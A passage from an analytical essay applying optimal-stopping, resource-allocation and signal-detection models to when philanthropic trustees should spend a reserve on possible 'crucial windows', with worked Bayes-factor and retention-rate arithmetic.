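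The left side is now what a unit loses over a decade of waiting, and the right side is the expected improvement from seeing one more signal. Border's *Notes on Simple Job Search Models* explains why there is only one cut-off. The value of refusing an offer doesn't depend on the offer, while the value of accepting rises with it, so the two can cross only once. Robert Axelrod's model of when to use up a military surprise has a threshold for much the same reason.

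Several of McCall's other results also apply to the trustees. Some of his workers never search, because they value their income or leisure without a job more than searching. They correspond to trustees for whom *v* is at least *W*. The expected length of a search is one divided by the chance that a given offer is good enough. Trustees who will spend on either signal in the worked example can therefore expect to wait about 83 decades, and those who will spend only on a 50% signal can expect to wait 500 decades, or 5,000 years (own arithmetic).

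McCall also shows that a worker who overrates future job offers stays unemployed longer than expected, and longer than would seem sensible to someone who knew the true distribution of offers. A worker who underrates them takes a job too early or gives up looking. Trustees risk overrating future signals in the same way if they rely on MacAskill's suggestion that later generations may have much better evidence than ours. They should let weak signals pass if that evidence will come, but if they are wrong to expect it, the fund may decline for centuries while they turn down the best signals anyone will see.

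A worker can correct this mistake. In another version of the model, the worker starts with a rough idea of the wage distribution, revises it by Bayes' rule after each offer, and adjusts the critical value. A worker who expected high wages at first will expect less after a run of poor offers. The trustees would find it much harder to learn this way. A worker may see dozens of offers in a year, but in the worked example the trustees would see a signal of any kind about once in eight centuries, and they might never find out whether it was a false alarm. They therefore have to set the trigger largely from their initial guess about the signals to come.

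Both models treat each draw as independent of the last, but signals may persist from one decade to the next, as they would in the case behind MacAskill's second reply to Lewis. Suppose that β is 0.9, so that a 1% signal would normally justify spending, but that the window, if there is one, will stay open for a second decade. By then the trustees will know whether it is real. If they wait, they have a 1% chance of spending in a certain window and a 99% chance of still holding the fund, which is worth

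0.9 × (0.01*V* + 0.99 × 0.0089*V*) ≈ 0.017*V*

compared with 0.01*V* from spending now. They should wait even if the money will do only a quarter as much good in the second decade as in the first (own arithmetic). The trigger is therefore higher for windows that last, provided that the trustees will learn something in the meantime. It is lower when a window is brief or when early money is worth many times more than late money. The assumption that they will know for certain within ten years is generous, and with slower learning the advantage of waiting shrinks.

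### Spending part of the fund

So far, each dollar has done as much good as the last, so if it is right to spend one, it is right to spend them all. *Hunting for superstars* (Meier and Soegner, 2023) reaches the same result for an investor who cares only about expected returns and must choose among projects as they come up. An optimal strategy is to invest everything or nothing, depending on a project's rank and when it appears. For a risk-averse investor, the best amount depends in a complicated way on what has happened before. Real trustees can divide a fund, and *High Risk Investment Models* contrasts this freedom with the best-known stopping problem, in which an employer interviews secretaries one by one and cannot hedge, because the employer must hire or reject each one outright.

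In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Carl Shulman objected to MacAskill's claim that if some future time is more influential than the present, the most obvious course is to invest resources for it. Shulman thought this overstated the case because spending has diminishing returns, with the first dollars in any period usually doing more good than later ones. It is therefore worth spending something in every period, and more in the more influential ones. If returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, a period with ten times the influence should get ten times the spending. He added that invested money grows, so even if today's fund were divided equally among periods, later periods would have more to spend. At 5% a year, each decade's share would be about 1.6 times the one before (own arithmetic).

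Logarithmic returns are one case of a more general rule. Suppose that when the trustees have already spent *x* in a decade, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to *x*^(−η). The *curvature* η measures how quickly returns diminish. If spending doubles, the value of the next dollar falls by half when η is 1 (the logarithmic case), by three quarters when η is 2, and by about 29% when η is 0.5. With *v* at zero, the trustees should keep spending until the next dollar is worth no more than a dollar left in the reserve. Calling the value of that reserved dollar λ,

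*qVx*^(−η) = λ, so *x* = (*qV*/λ)^(1/η)

Spending is therefore proportional to *q*^(1/η), up to the size of the fund. If the trustees would spend $100,000 at a posterior of 0.1%, a tenfold rise to 1% should increase their spending to $1 million if η is 1, about $320,000 if η is 2, and the whole $10 million if η is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

The formula overstates very large outlays, because each remaining dollar becomes more valuable as the fund runs down, which raises λ. If ordinary spending also does some good, spending should depend on the whole expected value, *v* + *q*(*V* − *v*), instead of *q* alone. Suppose money does 100 times as much good inside a window as outside. A rise in the posterior from 0.1% to 1% then increases the expected value by a factor of only 1.8, so with logarithmic returns the trustees should spend 1.8 times as much, not 10 times (own arithmetic). Spending ten times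 as much in response to this rise makes sense only if money would do thousands of times as much good inside the window as outside.

Operations researchers had studied a closely related problem in the 1970s. *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Systems* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1974) describes an investor with a fixed stock of money and a limited number of periods. Each period brings an investment opportunity with probability *r*, which the investor knows. The investor decides how much to put in, and that money is then gone. The same mathematics covers a defender with limited ammunition who does not know which days enemy planes will attack, and a research funder who does not know how many later proposals will get good reviews.

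If returns are convex, so that each extra dollar does more than the one before, the investor should put everything into the first opportunity. If returns are concave, meaning that they diminish, the best amount never falls as the remaining stock grows, and never rises as the number of periods left grows. For logarithmic returns, Derman and his co-authors give the exact amount. With *A* dollars in hand, an opportunity present and *n* periods left including this one, the investor should spend

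*A*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The denominator is the expected number of opportunities, counting the present one. *A Stochastic Sequential Allocation Model* (1975) has the full analysis, including a solution for returns that follow a power of the amount spent.

With 100 decades left and an opportunity in one decade in 10, the trustees should spend about $920,000 of their $10 million. If opportunities come in only one decade in 100, they should spend about $5 million. The share is larger when returns diminish more slowly. With η at 0.5, the share in the second case rises from half to about two thirds (own arithmetic). The model assumes that every opportunity is equally good, so their strength doesn't affect the share. As with the trigger, a signal's strength matters only relative to later signals. A fund that saw only 1% signals should therefore spend the same share on each as a fund that saw only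 50% signals equally often.

For logarithmic returns, the formula extends easily to signals of different strengths. If ordinary spending does no good, the share of the fund to spend is

*q*/(*q* + (*n* − 1)*p*)

because the average posterior in each later decade is the prior, *p* (own derivation). With Lewis's prior of one in a million and 100 decades left, the agent should spend 99% of the reserve on a 1% signal, which is very nearly dropping everything. But if the prior is 1 in 1,000, the same 1% signal justifies spending only about 9%. An agent with the higher prior has more reason to hold a reserve in the first place and less reason to empty it on a faint signal.

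Dividing the fund also removes most of the sensitivity to β. Suppose the yearly losses in the worked example are a risk of losing the whole fund. Investment growth then has no effect on the best share to spend, because under logarithmic returns 60% growth adds the same amount of good whether the fund started large or small. The *n* − 1 in the formula becomes the expected number of further decades the fund will survive. Raising the yearly risk from 5.0% to 5.8% raises the share the trustees should spend on a 1% signal from 86% to 88% (own arithmetic), whereas the same change took them from spending nothing to spending everything when every dollar did equal good.

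The two versions differ so much because they value very unlikely successes differently. A fund with a 5.0% yearly risk of ruin has only about a 0.3% chance of surviving until the first 50% signal. Surviving funds would be about 30 times their original size on average, and this growth makes up for the low chance of survival if all dollars count equally (own arithmetic), but not if the thirtieth $10 million does much less good than the first. For a donor who is small compared with the field, returns may hardly diminish, so the all-or-nothing rule and its awkward sensitivity still apply. For a fund large enough to use up the best opportunities in a window, spending in proportion is the better guide, and an error of half a point in the estimated loss does little harm.

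A reserve may also consist of people. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972), in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*, study workers of different ability and jobs of random value that arrive one at a time. A manager sees each job's value before assigning a worker, who cannot be used again. The best policy divides possible job values into bands, one for each remaining worker, and gives jobs in higher bands to abler workers. The bands' edges depend on how many jobs are still to come and how their values vary, but not on the workers' abilities. An organisation that holds back expert staff could likewise send some of them to a moderately promising signal and keep its best people for a stronger one.

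### Fixed costs and large outlays

MacAskill also favoured a mixture of spending and saving, but he doubted that returns diminish from the first dollar. Most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale, so he expected an S-shaped curve, in which the first dollars achieve little, the next achieve a great deal, and returns fall only after that. This, he wrote, would result in "a lumpier disbursement schedule".

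This is a serious problem for the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the first few dollars have enormous effects. Suppose that no project in a window works with less than $2 million. The $920,000 that the trustees should have spent under that assumption would then achieve nothing. They have to spend either at least $2 million or nothing in that window, and since the fund can pay for at most five such projects, they should not spend on some of the weaker signals. Fixed costs therefore bring back a trigger, even when returns diminish above the minimum.

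Shulman's examples in the same thread suggest that the minimum can be low. He thought that founding a field such as population ethics does far more good per person than making an established field 1% larger, which implies that early contributions are the most valuable. The two views are compatible if a few people can found a field. They conflict for projects such as a vaccine factory, where half the money buys nothing useful. A trustee needs to know which kind of project a window is likely to require, and an estimate of *V* for the average dollar does not include this.

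In *A Sequential Allocation Problem with Two Kinds of Targets*, Namekata, Tabata and Nishida (1979) work out how a fixed minimum changes the best rule. In their model, a whaler has a limited number of harpoons and days. Each day a large whale, a small whale or no whale may appear. One hit catches a small whale, but a large one takes several hits in the same encounter. Every harpoon has the same chance of hitting.

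When one hit is enough for either kind of whale, the whaler should never throw fewer harpoons because he has more of them, because fewer days remain, or because the whale is more valuable. With enough days left, he should throw one harpoon at a time at the more valuable kind and ignore the other. In the model, he loses no harpoons by waiting, so waiting does him no harm until the voyage nears its end. Trustees whose β is very close to 1 are in a similar position.

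Once a large whale needs several hits, much of this order disappears. A whaler with fewer harpoons than the required number of hits should ignore large whales. One with exactly that number should compare the reward for a large whale, multiplied by the chance that every harpoon hits, with the expected reward from using the harpoons singly on small whales. If the large whale has the higher expected reward, he should use all his harpoons on any large whale he meets, and ignore small whales while many days remain. If the small whales have the higher expected reward and many days remain, he should ignore large whales.

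When a whaler has more harpoons than the minimum, no simple rule holds. In a numerical example with two hits needed for a large whale and four days left, a whaler with two, three or four harpoons should throw them all at a large whale, but a whaler with five should throw none. He does better to wait because he may first meet a small whale worth one harpoon and then use the other four on a later large one. In this case, waiting gains him less than 0.1% of the expected reward (own arithmetic), so he would lose almost nothing by following a simpler rule.

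The size of the fund matters as much to the trustees as the strength of the signal. If the projects that matter in a crucial window cost $50 million each, trustees with a $10 million fund should ignore the signal unless they can first grow the fund or find partners. If the projects cost $8 million each, the trustees can afford only one, so they should treat the fund as usable only once. If the projects cost $100,000 each, the minimum cost of a project hardly matters, and the trustees can increase spending gradually as the probability of a window rises.

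## How should false alarms be weighed against missed windows?

The trustees' trigger has so far been a posterior probability, which depends on the prior, and estimates of the prior differ by a factor of thousands or more. Trustees who can't agree on a prior can instead decide how strong the evidence must be, whatever the prior. For that, they need to know how harmful false alarms and missed windows are, and how often their evidence would lead to each.

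### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Signal detection theory* is the standard framework for such choices. According to *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a study of aviation security, researchers developed it for radar in the Second World War and have since applied it in engineering, forensic science and medicine. *Beyond detection rate* describes the simplest version, in which an observer has to decide whether a signal is present from evidence on a single scale. The evidence tends to be higher when there is a signal, but noise makes the two cases overlap. The observer picks a point on the scale, the *criterion*, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Reporting a signal is a *hit* if there is one and a *false alarm* if there isn't. Staying silent is a *miss* if there is a signal and a *correct rejection* if there isn't.

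Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. As *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* explains, the curve always runs from the corner where the observer never reports a signal to the corner where the observer always does. The trustees' trigger is such a criterion. Moving it reduces either missed windows or false alarms but increases the other, and only better evidence can reduce both.

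*Scurich SDT project Final Report* calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgment, which the theory then combines with the base rate and other inputs. The trustees have less freedom, because how much good each error would forfeit follows from their estimates of the good that money does inside and outside a window and of how well the fund will hold its value.

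### The trigger as a Bayes factor

If a window is open, spending a unit of the reserve achieves *V*, whereas keeping it is worth *W*, so spending gains *V* − *W*. If no window is open, spending achieves only *v* and loses *W* − *v*. The trustees should spend when

*q*(*V* − *W*) ≥ (1 − *q*)(*W* − *v*)

This is the trigger of the stopping model in another form. The posterior odds, *q*/(1 − *q*), equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, so the condition becomes

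Bayes factor ≥ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*W* − *v*)/(*V* − *W*)

The loss from a false alarm is therefore what the reserve would have achieved later, minus whatever good the money does now, rather than the whole sum spent. In the worked example with β at 0.9, *W* was 0.0089*V* and *v* was zero, so failing to spend in a window loses about 111 times as much as a false alarm. If 100 such funds spend on a 1% signal and 99 are wrong, the one success still outweighs the 99 failures (own arithmetic).

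The prior appears in this formula twice, because *W* also depends on it. Suppose that ordinary spending does no good, and that the alarms the trustees are waiting for will catch a share *h* of all windows. In each later decade, the chance of catching one is *ph*. If alarms are rare, the fund will probably have shrunk to little before it meets one, so the value of waiting is roughly the sum of these chances, reduced by β for every decade:

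*W* ≈ *phV*(β + β² + β³ + …) = *phV* × β/(1 − β)

When *p* is small and *W* is much less than *V*, the required Bayes factor is close to *W*/(*pV*), which gives

Bayes factor ≥ β*h*/(1 − β)

The prior probability of a window cancels out. If windows are ten times rarer, a given piece of evidence is about ten times more likely to be a false alarm, but the reserve is worth a tenth as much, so spending it on a false alarm loses a tenth as much.

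With β at 0.9 and *h* at 1, the required Bayes factor is 9. An agent with a prior of 1 in 1,000 should then spend at a posterior of about 0.9%, and one with a prior of one in a million should spend at 9 in a million. They would need Bayes factors of about 1,000 and a million, respectively, to think a window is more likely open than not (own arithmetic). MacAskill limits the Bayes factor for evidence about our own century to 100, which is far too low to justify believing that a window is open in most versions of his argument. But evidence of that strength about a decade would justify spending whenever β is below 0.99. On these assumptions, agents with very different priors can still agree about which signals to act on.

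In the worked example, the 1% signal has a Bayes factor of about 9. Spending requires a factor of about 8 when β is 0.9 and about 42 when β is 0.98 (own arithmetic), so the advice switches from spending to saving at the higher β.

### Imperfect evidence

Alarms that catch every window and are rarely false are too much to hope for. If false alarms are frequent, the trustees will probably spend the fund on one before a window opens, which makes waiting less valuable. Writing *a* for the share of decades in which an alarm occurs, the required factor becomes

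β*h*/(1 − β + β*a*)

A lower trigger raises both *h* and *a*, so the trustees have to find the trigger that is consistent with the alarms it produces. Suppose each decade's evidence amounts to a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in ordinary decades and on 2 in windows. The table shows four triggers. Its last two columns give the value of the reserve as a multiple of the good expected from spending the whole fund at once without looking at the evidence (own calculations, assuming a small prior and that ordinary spending does no good).

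| Trigger (Bayes factor) | Windows caught | Ordinary decades with a false alarm | Value of reserve, β = 0.9 | Value of reserve, β = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 4.5% | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 40% | 1.2% | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The best trigger is a Bayes factor of about 4 when β is 0.9 and about 12 when β is 0.98. In each case, it equals the value of the reserve in the table. This is because evidence with a factor of 4 makes spending now worth four times as much as spending blindly, and the trustees should spend when waiting is worth no more than that.

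Waiting for "decisive" evidence is a serious mistake here. Trustees who spend only at a factor of 100 will almost never spend on a false alarm, but they will miss nine windows in ten. If β is 0.9, they would do better to spend the entire fund today without any evidence.

MacAskill assumed that people living at a hinge of history would almost certainly see signs of it. Another commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* gave counterexamples. Isaac Newton took the many recent inventions of his time as a sign that humanity was young and still catching up, not that progress had sped up, and Lucretius had argued similarly about the achievements of Greece and Rome. The commenter thought both had mistaken an exceptional period for an ordinary one. MacAskill replied that such misses give him no reason for a high posterior. He is right about belief, since a lower hit rate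 makes an alarm weaker evidence. If people recognise only half of all hinges, his Bayes factor falls from 100 to 50. But the reserve is then also worth about half as much, so the Bayes factor required to justify spending it falls in proportion. People who often miss windows therefore have less reason to build up a reserve, but an alarm still gives them as much reason to spend it.

### When the prior matters again

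The cancelling assumes that decades are independent, windows and signals last one decade, every dollar does equal good, and money takes effect at once. It also depends on how often new evidence arrives. If the trustees' evidence and the windows themselves changed only once a century, β per century would be 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The required factor would then be about 0.5, so waiting a century for a new signal would not be worthwhile even if the present evidence made a window slightly less likely (own arithmetic).

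The assumption most likely to fail is that ordinary spending does no good. If it does some, the required factor is roughly

β*h*/(1 − β) − *v*/(*pV*)

and the prior is back. Suppose money does 1,000 times as much good inside a window as outside, β is 0.9 and *h* is 1. The required factor is about 8 if the prior is 1 in 1,000, and about 4 if it is 1 in 5,000. If the prior is below about 1 in 9,000, the trustees should not hold a reserve at all (own arithmetic). A lower prior thus makes them less demanding, which may seem backwards. The explanation is that money spent on a false alarm still does ordinary good, and when windows are very rare, the reserve has little more than that to offer.

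Agents who disagree about the prior probability of a window can agree to spend after a strong signal but disagree about whether to save until one arrives. An agent with a high prior spends because the signal has made a window reasonably likely, while an agent with a very low prior would have spent even without the signal.

### How often alarms can come

Calibration limits how often alarms can occur. If a posterior of *q* appears in a share *a* of decades, *aq* cannot exceed the prior, *p*. Lewis's illustration uses a prior of one in a million, so a 1% signal can appear in at most one decade in 10,000.

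Lewis's wording suggests that a 1% signal recurs about every thousand years. If so, it appears in one decade in 100 and adds 1 in 10,000 to the average posterior. That is 100 times the prior, so either the prior is too low or the 1% is too high, by a factor of at least 100 (own arithmetic).

Correcting the example barely changes Lewis's advice about spending. If the 1% posterior is right, the prior must be at least 1 in 10,000, and at that value the signal's Bayes factor is about 100. If the prior is right, the posterior is at most 1 in 10,000, and the Bayes factor is again at most 100, a hundredth of what his numbers imply. A factor of 100 is still well above the required level unless β is close to 1. The correction matters more for the advice to save beforehand. With β at 0.9, the higher prior justifies a reserve if money does about 1,100 times as much good inside a window as outside, while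 under the lower prior it must do about 111,000 times as much (own arithmetic).

Trustees can use this limit to check themselves without learning which alarms were false. They would learn very little from the outcomes, because five false alarms in a row have a probability of 95% if each signal meant a 1% chance of a window, and 99.95% if it meant only 0.01%. Counting alarms is much more informative. If someone starts each decade from one in a million and sees 1% signals in two separate decades of a forty-year career, that should happen in fewer than one in 10 million such careers, assuming the decades are independent (own arithmetic). Either the prior was too low, the signals are too easily set off, or the decades are not independent.

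### Signals that persist

MacAskill's objection to Lewis's figures points to signals that last for many decades, whereas the rule above assumes that each lasts only one.

The calibration limit is tighter for signals that last, because it applies to the share of all decades in which a signal is present. If each 1% signal lasts a century and the prior is one in a million, a new signal can begin at most once in a million years (own arithmetic). An agent who thinks that signals last and that one has just appeared should probably replace the one-in-a-million prior with a higher one for the present era.

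If the probability of a window is 1% in this decade and in every later decade the reserve can reach, then 1% is the prior, not a signal, and it gives the trustees no reason to spend now. If β is 0.9 and future alarms will be reliable, they should wait until the probability rises to about 8% (own arithmetic).

Signals that last for a few decades fall in between. Suppose each decade during the signal has a separate 1% chance of containing a window, and the chance is almost zero afterwards. Suppose also that the trustees expect to be able to tell which windows are real by the next decade. Spending now is worth 0.01*V*. With β at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.009*V* if the signal lasts one more decade, so they should spend, and about 0.017*V* if it lasts two, so they should wait. If they will recognise only half of the windows, they should wait only if the signal lasts at least three more decades.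 If their evidence will never improve, they should spend immediately (own arithmetic).

MacAskill's objection supports a short wait in some cases, because a lasting signal gives the trustees a similar chance in the next decade. It doesn't support saving the whole reserve for a distant millennium, when the signal may be absent. If returns diminish logarithmically and the signal is equally strong for ten decades, then almost absent, the trustees should spend about a tenth of the fund now and the same amount in each of the next nine decades.

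### Windows that close

A real window opens on an unknown date, and evidence of it builds up from month to month. Statisticians call the related problem of noticing a change as soon as possible *quickest detection*. E. S. Page devised one of the best-known methods, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), to inspect factory output. The inspector adds up the logarithms of the Bayes factors from successive observations, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a fixed threshold. In Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian approach, the observer starts with a prior for the date of the change and raises an alarm when the posterior probability that it has already happened is high enough.

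*Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (2017) sets out a common version of the problem. The observer tries to minimize the worst-case average delay in detecting a real change, while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level. This makes sense for a machine that stays broken until somebody repairs it, because late detection is still useful.

Minimizing average detection delay is the wrong goal when a window closes. Suppose windows last eight years (own example). One method always detects them nine years after they open. Another detects half of them after two years and the rest after twenty. The first method has the shorter average delay, nine years against eleven, but it never detects a window before it closes, while the second does so half the time.

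*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends maximising the probability of detecting a temporary change within a fixed interval. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) applies a similar approach to a series of temporary changes, and cites earlier work that counts detection after the change has ended as a miss. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) compares methods by their power to detect a signal at a given probability of false detection. The problem is again one of hits and false alarms, but with a deadline for detection.

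*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) presents the model closest to the trustees' position. Several temporary episodes occur, with unknown starting dates and lengths. The observer can stop only once, and succeeds by stopping within a set number of observations after any episode begins. If only the first observation after an episode begins counts, the best rule is to compare the Bayes factor of the latest observation with a fixed threshold and ignore everything earlier. This is like the trustees' rule for windows that last one decade.

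If the observer has longer to respond, earlier evidence also matters. For each date when the episode might have begun within the allowed interval, the observer multiplies the Bayes factors of all observations since that date, then adds up the products. A CUSUM limited to the same interval would use only the largest product. Tajer and Heydari add the products because stopping now succeeds if the episode began on any of those dates.

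The threshold in Tajer and Heydari's best rule also moves with recent evidence, because strong evidence today raises the value of continuing as well as the value of stopping. This is similar to MacAskill's point about lasting signals. When the observer has two observations in which to respond, Tajer and Heydari prove that the value of continuing never grows faster than the value of stopping as today's evidence gets stronger, so an observer who should stop at one strength should also stop at any greater strength. For longer intervals, they prove only that, given the earlier evidence, the strengths at which the observer should stop form a single range, which may have an upper end above which the observer should wait.

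Their proofs assume that the observer knows exactly how the evidence behaves during an episode and outside one. Donors don't know this about crucial windows, so they can use a rule of the same form, but the proofs don't guarantee how well it will work.

### Time to recognise a window and time to act

Tajer and Heydari also compare the evidence an observer needs with the evidence a window can supply. Evidence is conveniently measured as the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, because the logarithms from successive observations add. The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms. The evidence supplied is about the length of the allowed interval times the average evidence per observation. When the window supplies much more evidence than the observer needs, a fixed threshold succeeds almost every time.

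Suppose that during a window the natural logarithm of the trustees' Bayes factor grows by 0.5 a year on average. At that rate, the Bayes factor reaches 9 after 4.4 years and 100 after 9.2 years. If the window lasts eight years, trustees who insist on a factor of 100 will typically be convinced only after it has closed.

A grant also takes time to have any effect, because an organisation first has to choose projects, hire people and perhaps build something. If this takes three years, trustees with a trigger of 9 have work under way after 7.4 years, just before the window closes. The evidence has to arrive within the first five years to be useful, and five years of evidence gives a Bayes factor of only about 12 (own arithmetic).

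These are averages, and real evidence comes unevenly. If the evidence is normally distributed, the trustees will reach a factor of 9 within five years in about 71% of windows and a factor of 100 in about 25%. When no window is open, a count started at a given moment has at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever reaching 9 and a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 (own arithmetic). Both triggers would do worse in practice, because the 71% and 25% figures assume the trustees start counting on the day the window opens.

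If it took five years instead of three to turn money into work, the useful evidence would amount to a factor of only about 4.5. Whether the trustees should act on that depends on what other windows they expect. If all windows are this short, alarms with a factor of 9 will rarely come in time, so *h* will be low and the required factor will fall. If longer windows are also likely, the reserve is worth more, and the trustees should let the short ones pass.

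The trustees can also reduce the delay by preparing early. Suppose a small part of the fund is enough to find projects and recruit a core team, and the trustees spend it when the Bayes factor reaches 3, after about 2.2 years. The team is ready at 5.2 years, and by then the factor has passed 9 and the trustees have released the rest of the money. This leaves 2.8 years of work inside the window instead of 0.6 (own arithmetic). A false alarm is much more likely at a factor of 3, but it wastes only the money spent on preparation.

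### Repeated alarms

A fund that spends only part of its money on each alarm can survive a false one, but repeated false alarms deplete it. If the trustees spend 30% of what remains at each of five alarms, they keep 17% of the original sum, before growth. The $10 million fund is then down to $1.7 million when a sixth alarm comes, and if every project in a window needs at least $2 million to work, the trustees cannot fund one. Investment growth can replace the money spent if alarms are far enough apart. With twenty years between them, net growth of about 1.8% a year would be enough (own arithmetic).

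Before counting an alarm as new, the trustees should check that its evidence is new. Five reports about the same danger may all rest on one observation or one argument. A report that only repeats what the trustees already know has a Bayes factor of 1, and they should not spend another 30% in response to it. The same is true if an alarm seems strong only because of an assumption that has already produced a false alarm.

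Whether 30% is the right share depends on how many more alarms the fund is likely to meet. Under the earlier formula for logarithmic returns, the right share is one divided by the expected number of alarms, counting the present one. A share of 30% therefore suits a fund that expects about 2.3 more alarms before something destroys it. If the risk of destruction is the same between each alarm and the next, that fund has only a 17% chance of surviving to the sixth alarm, counting the present one as the first, and it would have 17% of its money left by then. Trustees who expect nine more alarms should spend 10% each time, and they would still have 59% of their money after five alarms (own arithmetic).

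## What is gained and lost by waiting?

How many alarms a fund will last long enough to meet depends on the retention factor β, and the values used so far, such as 0.9 and 0.98 a decade, were only illustrations. Real trustees would have to estimate it from its parts. For a single year, the retention factor is

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *l*) / (1 + *c*)

where *g* is the return on investments after inflation, *l* is the chance that the fund fails or ends up serving other aims, and *c* is the rate at which a given amount of good becomes more expensive. The tenth power of this figure is β for a decade.

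### How fast a reserve grows

MacAskill starts by presuming that waiting is better. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and a donor who cares about the next billion years loses only a tiny fraction of that time by delaying for two centuries. The economist Philip Trammell said in an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that US shares had returned over 7% a year for the past hundred years. At that rate, money doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a century. He said any reason for spending now has to outweigh that growth.

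The world economy grows too. MacAskill calculates that if the fund's return is one percentage point above the world economy's growth rate, its share of the economy becomes only seven times as large in 200 years. Which figure matters depends on what the trustees will need to buy. If vaccine doses still cost what they do today, the fund can buy 17,000 times as many. But the prices of land, expert labour and political attention tend to rise with incomes, so the sevenfold figure is more accurate for these.

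Trammell's example of land suggests a bigger advantage for the patient. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land, so the right to the land from the hundredth year onwards costs about 10% of the full price. A buyer who can wait a century therefore gets about ten times as much land for the same money.

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% to young married craftsmen. After a century, each city was to spend most of its fund on public works, and he expected the rest to grow to about £4 million by the end of the second century. In 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, well short of the roughly $18 million that £4 million would have been worth at the exchange rate of his day (own arithmetic). Prices had also risen many times over, so the shortfall in real terms was even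 larger. It is encouraging that both funds survived for two centuries, but people remember them partly because they survived, so they may not be typical.

### What a reserve loses

A reserve can be lost to theft, war, bad management or confiscation, or its trustees' goals may gradually change. After briefly reviewing foundations and institutions from the past thousand years, Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that losses from confiscation and changed values together might be about 0.5% a year. He called the figure very tentative, and it covered only institutions that meant to last and had fairly well-defined values. Historians know much more about institutions that survived than about those that vanished, so the true rate may well be higher.

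Money is also useless after a catastrophe that ends civilisation. MacAskill cites Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk this century is about 1 in 6, or about 0.18% a year. Adding this to Trammell's figure gives a yearly risk of loss of about 0.7%, so the fund has about a 25% chance of lasting 200 years with its aims intact. MacAskill's sevenfold gain in the fund's share of the world economy then has an expected value of only 1.9 times the original share. At a yearly risk of 1%, the gain disappears (own arithmetic).

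Individuals who save privately may do much worse than institutions. If one saver in ten abandons the plan each year, a 5% annual return does not make up for the loss, and β is only about 0.57 per decade (own arithmetic). This is a reason to give a long-term reserve to an institution with a written purpose, though it does not show that the institution can be trusted for a thousand years.

Dividing the fund can reduce the risk of losing everything. A single fund with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within 200 years. If ten smaller funds in different countries each face the same yearly risk and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in that time is about 1% (own arithmetic). The expected loss is the same, so trustees who value every dollar equally gain nothing. Dividing the fund helps if each extra dollar does less good than the last, but does harm if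 a project needs more money than the surviving funds have.

### Problems that become dearer to solve

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how fast the cost of helping very poor people with cash rises. It assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. Income at the world's 10th percentile grew by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, while global shares returned about 5.2% a year over the last 125. At those rates, an invested donation does more good the longer the donor waits, and about twelve times as much after a century if nothing goes wrong (own arithmetic).

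A commenter doubted that benefit grows with the logarithm of income, because going from £1,000 to £2,000 a year seems to help a person far more than going from £20,000 to £40,000. Curvature measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the recipient's income rises, and the post's author acknowledged that the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes a curvature of 1.59 instead of 1. The table combines the post's figures with the 0.7% yearly loss above (own calculations).

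| Curvature | Yearly rise in the cost of a given benefit | β per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.6% | 1.20 |
| 1.59 | 4.2% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.92 |

All three curvatures are reasonable guesses, but waiting is clearly worthwhile under one, roughly neutral under another, and a losing plan under the third unless better opportunities appear.

Bouchard (2025) argues in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that waiting could save fewer lives, because the cost of saving a life may rise faster than the investment grows. A donor who gives $10 billion to GiveWell's top charities now, at $5,500 a life, saves about 1.8 million people. If the donor invests the money at 7% for a century, it grows to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, and the money would save only about 1.16 million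 people.

The result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow, as Bouchard acknowledges. The example implies that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, only slightly faster than the investment grows. Waiting would save more lives if that cost ended up below about $4.8 million. However, the $7.5 million is in today's money, and if the investment earns 5% after inflation instead of 7%, the delayed donation saves only about 175,000 people (own arithmetic).

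Moller (2006) assumes the opposite, that the real cost of saving lives is falling. This is one of his premises for delaying aid, although he does little to defend it. New medicines make some lives cheaper to save, but donors and governments tend to use the cheapest methods first. One commenter on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* worried that the best charities would soon have all the money they could use. The author replied that GiveWell had listed three charities in 2015 that it thought were 5 to 10 times as effective as giving cash, and seven in 2018 that it thought were 5 to 15 times as effective. Another commenter pointed out that three years is a very short record.

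None of this gives a value of β for crucial windows. According to the post, there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. A donor saving for windows has to guess *c*, and a wrong guess can easily matter more than everything the donor knows about investment returns.

### The philanthropist's paradox

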